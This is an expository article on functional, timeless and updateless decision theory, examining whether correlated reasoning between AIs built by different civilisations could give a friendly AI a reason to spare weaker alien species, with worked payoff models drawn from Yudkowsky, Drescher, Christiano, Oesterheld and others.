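# Functional decision theory and correlated choices between civilisations that build friendly AI

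## What do functional, timeless and updateless decision theory say?

Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that a rational agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. Its literature deals mostly with puzzles about boxes, coins and prisoners, but the theory also bears on how AIs built by different civilisations should act. Suppose that a civilisation builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, and that an alien civilisation beyond any possible contact does the same. Each AI will have to decide how to treat species other than its makers. Neither AI can influence the other, but if they reason alike, their choices may be linked. Some writers have concluded that each AI would then have a reason, by its own makers' values, to treat other species well.

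In this discussion, a friendly AI is a superintelligent AI that acts on the considered values of the civilisation that built it, meaning what its makers would want after reflection. It need not be friendly to anyone else. The AI will look after aliens if its makers' considered values include the welfare of aliens. If those values give aliens no weight, it will value an inhabited planet only for its matter and energy and treat the inhabitants as an obstacle. A misaligned AI has goals that are not those of its makers, and the standard example is a paperclip maximiser, which wants only paperclips. A friendly AI can be as dangerous to an alien species as a paperclip maximiser is to everyone, unless its makers care about that species or it has some indirect reason for restraint. Decision theory might provide such a reason.

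### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) begin with an agent who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. Each must cooperate or defect, in separate rooms and without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The dollar payoffs represent how much each player values the outcome.

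| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| The agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the action with the best effects. Her action has no effect on her twin, so she assigns the twin's cooperation a probability *p* that doesn't depend on what she does. Her expected payoff is $1,000,000*p* if she cooperates and $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 if she defects, so she defects whatever *p* is. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

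Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the action that she would be happiest to learn she had taken. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would conclude that her twin had too and that she would get $1,000,000. She would get only $1,000 if she learned that she had defected, so she cooperates.

An agent who follows FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards her reasoning as a function that both players are computing, and she considers what would happen under each possible output. Because the function always gives the same answer to the same input, either both players cooperate or both defect. She can therefore ignore the two corners of the table in which they act differently.

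Exact copies are rare, and the theory does not require one. The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she is right 99% of the time and has already gone. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice can no longer change their contents, and usually finds only the $1,000. Evidential and functional reasoners take only the opaque box and usually find the million. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, and FDT counts that model as another place where the decision occurs, even though she is not a copy of the agent.

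EDT and FDT disagree about the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional reasoners smoke because their choice can't affect whether they have the lesion, which contains no model of anyone's decision. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an agent following this version of EDT would smoke, but point out that she would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

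Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish mere correlation from subjunctive dependence, which holds between two physical systems when both compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would give no information about the other. The calculators do not need a common maker. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two of them on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, and they suggest that two species might likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. FDT could contribute to relations between civilisations out of contact only through this kind of dependence.

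### The rule as a formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the FDT rule as follows.

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- *P* is her probability distribution over how the world might be. It covers mathematical facts she has not worked out, such as the output of a given function, along with physical ones.
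- *G* is a graph of what depends on what, by logic as well as by physical cause.
- *a* is an action, and 𝒜 is the set of actions open to her.
- *V* is the value of the outcome by her own utility function, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over outcomes weighted by their probability.
- FDT with underlined inputs is a variable inside her model of the world. It stands for the output of her own decision procedure on those inputs. The underlining marks it as a name for that output, which she need not know yet.
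- "do" is an intervention, an operation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. She sets the variable to *a*, recomputes whatever lies downstream of it in the graph, and leaves everything else alone.
- "argmax" picks out the action for which the quantity after it is highest.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both depend on the decision variable. A functional agent calculates that setting this variable to "one box" gives a 99% chance of a full box and an expected value of $990,000, compared with a 1% chance and $11,000 for "both boxes". A causal agent does a similar calculation but intervenes on the variable for her physical act, which leaves the forecast unchanged. An evidential agent makes no intervention and takes the average value of outcomes conditional on her act. All three maximise expected utility, but they differ over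 which parts of the world to imagine changing along with the choice.

The formula takes the graph *G* as given, but there is no agreed account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output.

### From superrationality to timeless decision theory

The idea that similar reasoners can count on one another is older than the formula. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) described writing to twenty friends to invite each to play a single-round prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen. Each player would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would receive $95. The players could not consult one another. One of them, Sidney Nagel, reasoned as a causal theorist would that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so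 he might as well take the others' choices as fixed, and he defected with regret.

Hofstadter thought this a mistake. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason alone determines the right choice in the dilemma, every rational player will make the same choice. Either all cooperate or all defect, and each player does better if all cooperate. Hofstadter called people who see this and cooperate "superrational". His argument works only on players who follow it, however, and by his own account nearly all of his friends missed the critical step. They were clever and had identical instructions, so intelligence and a shared predicament were not enough to make them reason alike.

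Yudkowsky presented timeless decision theory (TDT) as, among other things, a formal version of superrationality. His earlier sketch, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), states that an agent should choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation it implements, including the output of every other instance and simulation of that computation. He based his argument on how people already handle uncertainty about arithmetic. Someone who knows the complete physical state of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456, may still not know the product. When the Mars display shows 56,088, that person expects the same number on Venus. Physical causes alone cannot explain this inference, because the person already knew all of them. Yudkowsky therefore added a node to the causal graph for the unknown result of the computation, and had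 the agent treat its own decision as such a node.

Civilisations came up almost at once, in a reply beneath that post that was evidently Yudkowsky's own. The writer supposed that most biological species able to build a friendly AI would know, when choosing its decision theory, that other such species were making a correlated choice. Humanity might thus already belong to a large correlated group. He called his understanding of these issues shaky and said he would not dare try much of this in real life.

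### What "updateless" adds

Under TDT, the agent still revises its probabilities in the ordinary way when it learns something, which can leave the agent worse off. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) illustrates this with Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do. Omega has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and it asks the agent for $100, with no second round to follow. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

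Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying looks like a pure loss of $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent who could have signed a contract to pay in advance would have done so, but Omega gave no warning. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse, and TDT's recommendation seems undefined. An agent that has updated on tails assigns heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 no longer affects its decision.

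Wei Dai proposed leaving that update out. *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March 2009 and Dai's proposal to 13 August; the name updateless decision theory (UDT) came later. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The agent also has a list of the worlds it cares about, which Dai treats as programs too, and it gives each world a weight. For each possible output, the agent works out how all those worlds would run, and it returns the output with the best weighted total. In the mugging, the losing world contains the agent and the winning world contains Omega's prediction of the agent. The output "pay" costs $100 in the losing world and brings in $10,000 in the winning one. Both worlds keep their original weight of one half, so the agent pays even though it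 knows it lost the toss.

An updateless agent still acts differently after different observations. Dai gives an example in which balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and an AI must repeatedly state the probability that the next ball will be red. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those remaining, which is one half at the start and four ninths after a red ball has been drawn. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same answers. The updateless agent, however, chooses its whole policy at once, by how well that policy does across all the worlds it considered possible at the start.

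This reasoning depends heavily on the starting weights. Commenters on Nesov's post invented a rival being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With the original stakes, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting this rival, as opposed to Omega, is below about 33%. Some commenters replied that the puzzle stipulates Omega's presence and that the rival is far less likely. That is a fair defence of the puzzle, but any real application needs a basis for choosing the weights. An AI that already knows it is the stronger party would also need one to work out what it would have agreed to before it knew.

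In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) singled out two insights from this work as the most promising for further research, choosing policies instead of single acts and using logical counterfactuals. FDT combined them two years later. "Logical decision theory" is the family name for TDT, UDT, FDT and whatever finished theory may replace them. In the FDT formula, the observation *x* only determines which variable the agent intervenes on, namely the output of her procedure given *x*, and never rules out any worlds. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show that the two ingredients can be separated. Treating the copy's choice as a logical consequence of one's own produces cooperation in the twin dilemma, while declining to condition on observations leads an agent to leave the $1,000 behind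 in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and she can see the million.

Many philosophers disagree with the theory about that transparent case. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that an agent who can see what is in both boxes should take both, because she is then certain to be $1,000 better off, even though people who reason this way mostly end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do across the whole range of cases. The two sides disagree about what to call rational, and more examples are unlikely to settle that.

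Powerful AIs may not all converge on the same decision theory, even if they can rewrite themselves. Yudkowsky argues that a causal reasoner with this ability would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems. But Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would change only how it handles future dilemmas, not those already under way. It rewrites itself to influence those who will later predict it. This can't influence an alien AI beyond all causal contact, so a causal reasoner sees nothing to gain by rewriting how it deals with such an AI.

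### Whose utility the agent maximises

FDT maximises the agent's own utility, *V*, and its formula has no term that rewards cooperation as such. Its followers may seem good-natured in these puzzles, where they leave money in boxes, pay a stranger for a lost bet and cooperate where others defect. But in a prisoner's dilemma against a machine whose lever has jammed at "cooperate", an FDT agent defects, because nothing about the machine depends on her decision procedure and defecting earns her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. She would also take both of Newcomb's boxes if someone had filled them without trying to predict her.

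If the values of a friendly AI's makers do not already protect aliens, the AI will hold back from harming them only when holding back gets more of what its makers value than harming them would. This is true whether the AI follows functional, timeless or updateless decision theory. It can happen only if something the makers care about depends on how the AI decides.

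## How could our AI's choice about aliens be linked to an alien AI's choice about us?

A friendly AI may gain nothing from an alien species by leaving it alone. But elsewhere in a very large universe, or in other branches of this one, an AI built by aliens may have power over humans, or over beings so like humans that our AI's makers would count them as their own kind. If the alien AI's decision about them is linked to our AI's decision about the species it has met, our AI has a reason to spare that species.

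1. Each AI has a weaker civilisation in its power. Ours has found a planet of aliens, and an AI built by other members of that alien species, far out of reach, has found a planet of our kind.
2. Each AI gives weight to what happens to its makers' kind elsewhere, because its makers do.
3. Both AIs face the same decision problem. Sparing the weaker civilisation has a cost, but each AI would gain more from the other's restraint than it would lose by its own.
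4. Both AIs reason in similar ways, so if ours spares, the alien AI is more likely to spare too.
5. Each AI should therefore choose as if it were choosing for both, and both should spare.

Our AI needs only a reasonable chance that an alien AI exists, not evidence of a particular one, although if there is none, our AI's choice isn't linked to anything. It is also a substantial assumption that the makers care about their own kind elsewhere, and decision theory can't supply that concern if they lack it. Makers who care only about themselves and their descendants are already safe once their AI has won, and they place no value on people on a distant planet, however human those people are.

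In this version, two species' AIs each decide whether to spare the other species, but the argument also works in a ring. Our AI could spare species A while A's AI spares species B and B's AI spares humans. The AI researcher Gary Drescher described this pattern in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009). He pointed out that the person you help is often not the person whose help you need, and that your decision about one stranger may instead mirror a different stranger's decision about you. He thought this gives you a reason to help even if your benefactor will never hear of it, and even if you already know you have received the help.

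Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, had tried to show that real choices and ethics are possible in a purely mechanical universe. In the talk, he defined a property that the universe had a billion years ago if, and only if, the laws of physics lead from its state then to his right hand being up now. If the universe is deterministic, he can raise his hand and the past will have had the property. He hasn't changed the past, but he has as much choice about that property as about his hand. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it never makes sense to act for the sake of something one can't cause. It supports the argument about AIs less, because Drescher's definition guarantees the link between the hand and the past, while only similar reasoning could link two AIs.

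Drescher noticed that his conclusion resembles the golden rule, since it tells people to treat others as they would like others in similar situations to treat them, though the reason for following it is self-interested. His argument depends on an assumption from Hofstadter's superrationality, that all the players are perfectly rational and know this about one another. He hoped that a weaker link between ordinary reasoners would be enough, but he knew of no satisfactory treatment of the question.

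### When sparing is worth the cost

A small model shows how strong the link has to be. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that sparing the weaker civilisation costs our AI *c*, in units of whatever its makers value, and that having their kind spared elsewhere is worth *b*. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the alien AI spares if ours does, and *p*₀ the probability that it spares if ours does not. Sparing then has an expected value of *bp*₁ − *c*, and not sparing has an expected value of *bp*₀. Sparing is better when

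$$b\,p_1-c>b\,p_0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad b\,(p_1-p_0)>c.$$

If *r* stands for the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀, the rule is

$$r\,b>c.$$

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, *r* has to exceed 0.1. The next table applies these values to three pairs of probabilities.

| Chance the alien AI spares if ours spares | Chance it spares if ours does not | *r* | Value of sparing | Value of not sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
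| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In the middle row, the alien AI will almost certainly be merciful, so our AI does better by taking the planet. In the bottom row, the alien AI will probably show no mercy, but sparing is slightly better. Our AI therefore has a reason to be kind only if alien AIs' kindness varies with its own, however likely they are to be kind.

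If *b* rises to 100, *r* only has to exceed 0.01, but if *b* falls to 2, *r* has to exceed 0.5. If *b* is no greater than *c*, no link is strong enough, because *r* cannot be more than 1.

That last case is a real possibility. Suppose the makers value their own kind strictly in proportion to the matter and energy it controls. They would then value a planet that our AI gives up here about as much as a similar planet that humans keep elsewhere, so *b* would roughly equal *c* and sparing would never be the better choice. The argument works only for makers who think that destroying an existing population is much worse than going without one more planet. Many people think this, but the makers of an AI might decide on reflection that new people matter as much as existing ones.

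The link also depends on what the alien AI would gain or lose by sparing us. It might use exactly the same decision procedure as our AI but have makers who don't care about their kind elsewhere. It would then choose not to spare us, whatever our AI chose, and *r* would be close to zero. The premises therefore require both AIs to face the same problem as well as to think alike.

### A prisoner's dilemma without sympathy

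Whenever *b* is greater than *c*, the two AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the alien AI does, ours is better off by *c* if it takes the planet. Yet both AIs are better off if both spare (9 each in the illustration) than if neither does (0 each).

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* to remove the feeling that mutual mercy is simply the nicer outcome and that the AIs should find some way to reach it. He thought the usual stories about two prisoners mislead people, because readers can't really pretend not to care about a partner's extra years in jail. In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. A paperclip maximiser from another dimension wants the substance to make paperclips. It cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humanity can't offer to make any here. Each side has one chance to seize more of the substance,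 but seizing it destroys some.

| | The maximiser cooperates | The maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Almost anyone would rather save three billion people than save two billion and let the paperclip maximiser have two paperclips. The maximiser has no feelings, so cheating it can't hurt it. Even so, both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A friendly AI whose makers give aliens no weight is in the same position as humanity here, so it needs a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on caring whether the aliens are destroyed.

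Under the rule *rb* > *c*, cooperation is worthwhile when *r* exceeds *c*/*b*. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, the maximiser's cooperation saves two billion lives and humanity's own cooperation loses one billion, so the threshold is 0.5. In the version in Drescher's talk, the players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing, so the threshold is about 0.01. It is only 0.001 in the twin dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, where the stakes are a million dollars against a thousand. Cooperation looks easy to justify in that dilemma partly because the benefit is so much larger than the sacrifice. Nobody knows what *c*/*b* would be for an AI deciding about aliens.

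### What each decision theory puts in place of *r*

All the main decision theories could use this rule, but they disagree about how to work out *r*.

| Theory | What takes the place of *r* | Its value if both AIs run the same procedure on the same input | Its value if only a shared background cause makes them similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The change in the alien AI's chance of sparing that our AI's act brings about | 0 | 0 |
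| Evidential | The difference that learning of our AI's act would make to that chance | 1 | Above 0, unless our AI already knows the cause |
| Functional and timeless | The change in that chance when our AI supposes that its decision procedure has a different output | 1 | 0 |
| Updateless | A difference between whole policies, worked out from the probabilities the AI had before it observed anything | 1 | Depends on the version |

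A causal reasoner considers only the effects of its act, and no signal can pass from that act to the alien AI. For this reasoner, *p*₁ therefore equals *p*₀ and *r* is zero, so no benefit, however large, can justify even the smallest sacrifice. This holds even if the alien AI is an exact copy of ours.

Before any of the newer theories existed, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined the opposite extreme, a double in the other half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. If Leslie wanted a bird killed there, he would only have to throw a stone at one here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for ensuring that things get done. With such a double, *r* is 1 and the rule reduces to *b* > *c*.

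Evidential and functional reasoners agree about Leslie's double but can disagree when the likeness is weaker. Suppose that natural selection makes the species that build AIs either generally merciful or generally ruthless, and that nobody knows which. If our AI spares, this is some evidence that such species are merciful, and hence that the alien AI will spare too. An evidential reasoner counts this towards *r*, while a functional reasoner treats it like the smoking lesion and leaves it out. Even the evidential reasoner may gain little from it, because an AI that already knows its makers' values in detail has most of this information before it decides.

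Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to explain why they reject the evidential method. An agent can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she had taken the $1, we could infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. That doesn't make taking the $1 a good choice, since ordinarily it would leave her $99 poorer. Similarly, the news that our AI had spared a planet might be evidence of favourable facts that sparing it would not bring about.

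A functional reasoner can calculate *r* easily in one kind of case. Suppose the alien AI has probability *q* of choosing by the same procedure as ours, on the same input, and otherwise spares with probability *m*, independently of our AI's choice. If the procedure returns "spare", the alien AI spares with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*. If it returns "don't spare", that probability is (1 − *q*)*m*. The difference is *q*, so *r* = *q*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, our AI should spare if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the alien AI is running the same procedure on the same input.

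Two AIs from different planets would almost never run exactly the same procedure. More often, their procedures would be partly alike. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model of an agent still depends on her decision, but less strongly, much as one calculator is a slightly less certain guide to another if either might malfunction. However, a malfunctioning calculator is still meant to do the same sum, while an alien AI may be doing a somewhat different one. Working out *r* would then require an account of logical counterfactuals, which the theory still lacks.

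An updateless AI keeps the weights it first gave to possible worlds, so it considers both the worlds where it has power over an alien species and those where aliens have power over its makers' species. This can make the two AIs' decision problems more alike, because neither AI reasons only from its own position of strength.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has analysed a dilemma in which two civilisations catch sight of each other through a wormhole. They have never met and will never meet again after that day. Each sends one person to play a single round of a game. A player who cooperates runs a 1% risk of death, and a player who defects exposes the other to a 2% risk. Each therefore faces a 1% risk if both cooperate and a 2% risk if both defect, but a player is safer defecting whatever the other does. Christiano leaves aside any commitments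 the players could have made beforehand and distinguishes three reasons why someone might still cooperate.

- **Kindness** is caring about the other player. Let *K* be how much a player values the other's survival compared with her own. Cooperating is worthwhile if *K* is above 0.5, because it spares the other person twice the risk that it costs her.
- **Correlation** is a direct link between the two decisions, which exists because two people in such an odd position may think about it in similar ways. Its strength, *C*, is the difference that a player's own cooperation makes to the probability that the other cooperates. It is also enough on its own if it is above 0.5.
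- **Reciprocity** is a link between a player's decision and the other's belief about that decision. It matters if the other player predicts her well and cooperates only with people whom she expects to cooperate. Its strength, *R*, is the difference in the other's chance of cooperating that comes through the prediction.

Christiano compares reciprocity to an ordinary sale. A seller hands over a toaster for a dollar because the buyer will pay only if that is the seller's policy, and the buyer can predict that policy instead of meeting the seller. The two parties needn't resemble each other, so long as one can predict the other. A causal reasoner would have a reason to cooperate only if the prediction were a simulation and she might be the person being simulated.

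As a first approximation, he recommends cooperating when *K* + *C* + *R* is above 0.5. This sum is slightly too high when *K* and *C* are both large, because the other player takes on a 1% risk if the correlation leads her to cooperate, and a kind player would mind that.

The argument about the two AIs relies on correlation, and the *r* in the rule corresponds to *C*. It doesn't assume any kindness towards the weaker aliens, though a little kindness makes sparing them easier to justify. If their survival is worth *k* to the makers, the AI should spare them when *rb* + *k* > *c*. The argument also doesn't assume reciprocity, since neither AI has to predict what the other will do and respond to it. Drescher's older term for his own argument, "subjunctive reciprocity", is confusing here because he describes correlation in Christiano's sense. In the postscript to his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky does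 describe reciprocity, suggesting that agents can rationally cooperate when the other player will cooperate if it expects them to.

The line between correlation and reciprocity is not always sharp. People may be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for the same evolutionary reasons. Such kindness includes a rough prediction about strangers, even though nobody makes it consciously. The distinction is still useful for the two AIs, because better knowledge of other minds can strengthen reciprocity without making those minds more alike.

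Christiano expects that none of the three would usually be strong enough alone. He thinks people may not care much about aliens, *C* could be extremely small, and reciprocity alone would require far better predictions than humans can now make. He believes most of the incentive comes from combining them.

Suppose that similar games take place all over a very large universe. If one player cooperates, this is evidence that slightly more of the others do too. The share of players who cooperate goes up by the average correlation, written E[*C*]. The benefits go to players in general, whom she values at the average E[*K*], so they are worth 2% × E[*C*] × E[*K*] to her. The costs fall on the players who cooperate, and those are disproportionately the ones who think as she does. The costs therefore amount to 1% × E[*CK*], where E[*CK*] is the average of *C* multiplied by *K*. Cooperation is worthwhile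 when

$$\mathrm{E}[CK]<2\,\mathrm{E}[C]\,\mathrm{E}[K].$$

If every correlation in this formula were a thousand times smaller, both sides would shrink by the same factor and the answer would not change, so a tiny *C* no longer rules out cooperation. The answer depends on whether the players whose choices correlate with hers are also the ones she cares about most. In a small universe, she is the main example of such a player, which counts against cooperating, but in a large enough one, her own share of the total is negligible. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) builds on this combination of correlation and concern for what happens far away.

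Reciprocity can add a reason to cooperate even when the predictions are poor. The other player may be able to tell only that she faces someone who tends to overthink things. If her beliefs about overthinkers are accurate on average, then one overthinker's cooperation is evidence that she expects a little more cooperation from all of them and treats them all a little better. Overthinkers as a group bear the losses from cooperating and receive the benefits, so an overthinker who cares impartially about the whole group has a strong reason to cooperate, while one who cares only about herself has a much weaker one. Christiano considers the assumption about accurate beliefs the riskiest step, and more plausible for updateless agents than for others. He also says there is a good chance that his whole picture is wrong.

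Applied to AIs, the result depends on how partial the makers are to their own kind. Suppose that there are *N* human-built AIs, each with an alien civilisation in its power, and *N* alien AIs, each with a human one. If our AI spares, each alien AI becomes more likely to spare by *r*, and each of the other human-built AIs becomes more likely to spare by *s*. Our makers care about humans everywhere, so they count the costs to the other human-built AIs as well. Sparing is better when

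$$N\,r\,b>c\,\big(1+(N-1)\,s\big).$$

With *N* = 1, this is the original rule. When *N* is very large, the rule is approximately *rb* > *sc*, so for given payoffs only the ratio of *r* to *s* matters. Take *b* = 10 and *c* = 1 again, with *r* at only 0.001. With one AI on each side, sparing has an expected gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1. With a million AIs on each side and *s* at 0.005, the expected gain is 10,000 and the expected loss about 5,000, so our AI should spare. If *s* is 0.02, the loss rises to about 20,000 and it should not. Human-built AIs could easily resemble one another much more closely than they resemble alien ones, and with these payoffs the argument for sparing fails once *s* is ten times *r*.

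## How alike must two AIs be for their choices to be correlated?

The case for sparing weaker aliens depends on *r*, the difference that our AI's choice makes to the chance that an alien AI spares humans. When there are many AIs, it also depends on how *r* compares with *s*, the difference that our AI's choice makes to the choices of other human-built AIs. Thought experiments usually guarantee a correlation by making the players copies of each other. AIs from different planets would have different designers and histories, so any correlation between their choices would need another source.

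### From a near-copy to any intelligent being

Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, introduce ECL with a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. They then replace the copy with seven other players in turn, each less like the agent than the last.

| The other player | What could still make the two choices match |
|---|---|
| A near-copy wearing shoes of a different colour | The whole decision process |
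| A near-copy made a day ago and put in slightly different surroundings | Almost everything except a day's memories and mood |
| A near-copy made a year ago and put in a different environment | Character and habits of thought, unless the year changed them |
| An identical twin with a slightly different upbringing | Genes and most of a culture |
| A random human | A human brain and some common ideas about fairness and self-interest |
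| A random intelligent animal, possibly an alien | Whatever natural selection tends to produce in intelligent species |
| A random intelligent being, possibly an AI | Only what anything needs in order to reason well |

Chi and Aldred claim only that the link weakens from row to row, and they don't quantify it. The right-hand column gives what the link would have to rest on. An AI and its near-copies would want the same things, so they would have little reason to bargain. The argument about aliens therefore depends on the link in the bottom rows, where it is weakest. Hofstadter's experiment with his friends suggests that even the link with a random human may be weak.

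A friendly AI belongs partly in each of the last two rows. Its values come from an evolved species, but engineers designed how it reasons. Two species might have similar values because evolution shaped both, and their AIs would then face similar payoffs. That wouldn't guarantee that the AIs reason alike, and two AIs could reason alike on behalf of makers who want very different things.

Chi and Aldred treat correlation as a property of particular decisions rather than of whole agents. Two near-copies wearing different-coloured shoes will give different answers when asked the colour of their shoes, while an alien calculator and a human one will agree about a sum. So an alien AI's choice can be correlated with our AI's even if the two are unalike in general, as long as they handle this question in the same way.

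### Would capable AIs converge?

Chi and Aldred describe two ways that agents could come to reason alike. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, capable agents should tend to find it. If there isn't, successful agents should still converge, because some ways of reasoning work better than others. Chi and Aldred expect some agents to cooperate with their copies, generalise from that case and arrive at something like ECL. They acknowledge that this line of argument is contested. It would also link our AI only to the agents who arrive at something like ECL.

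The second route may not cover decisions about distant aliens, because competition rewards methods that work on problems whose results somebody experiences. An AI that reasons badly about physics will build bad machines, and one that misjudges its rivals will lose to them. But an AI that ignores its link with unreachable aliens suffers no setback that could correct it, since the aliens do the same thing whether or not it takes the link seriously. Competition could favour a general habit of cooperating with similar agents, which an AI might then extend to aliens, but it could just as easily favour cooperating only with agents within reach.

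The AIs also have to recognise that they face the same choice, even though no option is labelled "cooperate". Chi and Aldred illustrate how agents might do this with an example involving three players. Player A can keep $1 or clap her hands, which gives B $4. B can keep $1 or whirr her antenna, which gives C $5, and C can keep $2 or stamp her wheel, which gives A $7. Nobody can repay the player who helps her, and no two players have the same physical actions. But A can describe her choice as "keep" or "give" and expect the others to describe theirs that way too. She gives, because she gets $7 if she and C both give and $1 if they both keep.

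However, the example assumes that all three know they make decisions in very similar ways. Chi and Aldred suggest imagining three copies of one language model with almost identical prompts. This shows how similar minds could choose the same description of a decision despite different circumstances, but not that minds with different origins would. Our AI might describe its choice as whether to spare a weaker civilisation, while an alien AI in the same position might describe it as how to use a planet's resources or whether to honour an old law of its makers.

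Some descriptions of a policy are too convenient because they exempt the agent choosing it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the 2017 paper by Oesterheld that introduced ECL, imagines a player named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis would like everyone to follow this policy, but the other players have no reason to adopt it. They have the same kind of reason to exempt themselves, so his choice only makes it more likely that a player called Dana exempts Dana. Similarly, an AI that reasons "powerful AIs should show mercy, except ours" only makes it more likely that other AIs exempt themselves.

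Correlation is harder to judge when circumstances differ, even between identical reasoners. Oesterheld describes three players who each own some strawberry or vanilla cake, like the flavours to different degrees and may send pieces to one another without communicating. If you prefer vanilla and send strawberry to a player who strongly prefers it, should you expect vanilla in return, and how much? Oesterheld thinks such probabilities are hard to assign even if the players know that they use the same algorithm. A slight difference in the stakes may leave the right choice obvious. But our AI could be considering a barren moon with a few thousand inhabitants while an alien AI considers a planet with ten billion, and our AI's decision to spare the moon might be only weak evidence that the alien AI would spare the planet.

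### The reasons behind a choice

An agent's choice is evidence only about the choices of others who act for the same reasons. Oesterheld imagines a game against nineteen people who mock superrationality whenever they can. If you cooperate because of superrationality, you learn nothing about what they will do. Similarly, if our AI spares a planet because of a correlation, its choice is correlated only with those of AIs that also take such correlations seriously, even if our AI otherwise resembles a causal reasoner.

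The AIs need some way to estimate how correlated their choices are, though they don't need detailed models of each other. Since neither can observe the other, our AI would have to rely on general theories about how intelligence arises and what kinds of minds survive, and those theories might be badly wrong.

Learning more might not help. Oesterheld notes that we usually know enough about other people for our own choices to add little evidence about theirs. Suppose our AI simulated a representative sample of alien AIs and found that 30% of them spare the weaker species. An evidential reasoner would then expect about 30% of the rest to do so too, regardless of its own choice, and *r* would be close to zero. An updateless reasoner might avoid this by choosing its policy as if it had not yet seen the simulations, but it would still need starting probabilities that linked its choice to theirs.

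### Close copies, weak links and opposite choices

Oesterheld doubts that an agent's choices are correlated only with those of very close copies, or that a slight difference in mood or in the order in which two agents consider an argument would be enough to end the correlation. His reason is that a very wide range of minds can follow the same decision theory. For example, two agents can both follow evidential decision theory while having different values and different ways of assigning probabilities. He admits that no definite conclusion is possible without agreed theories of decision and of how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

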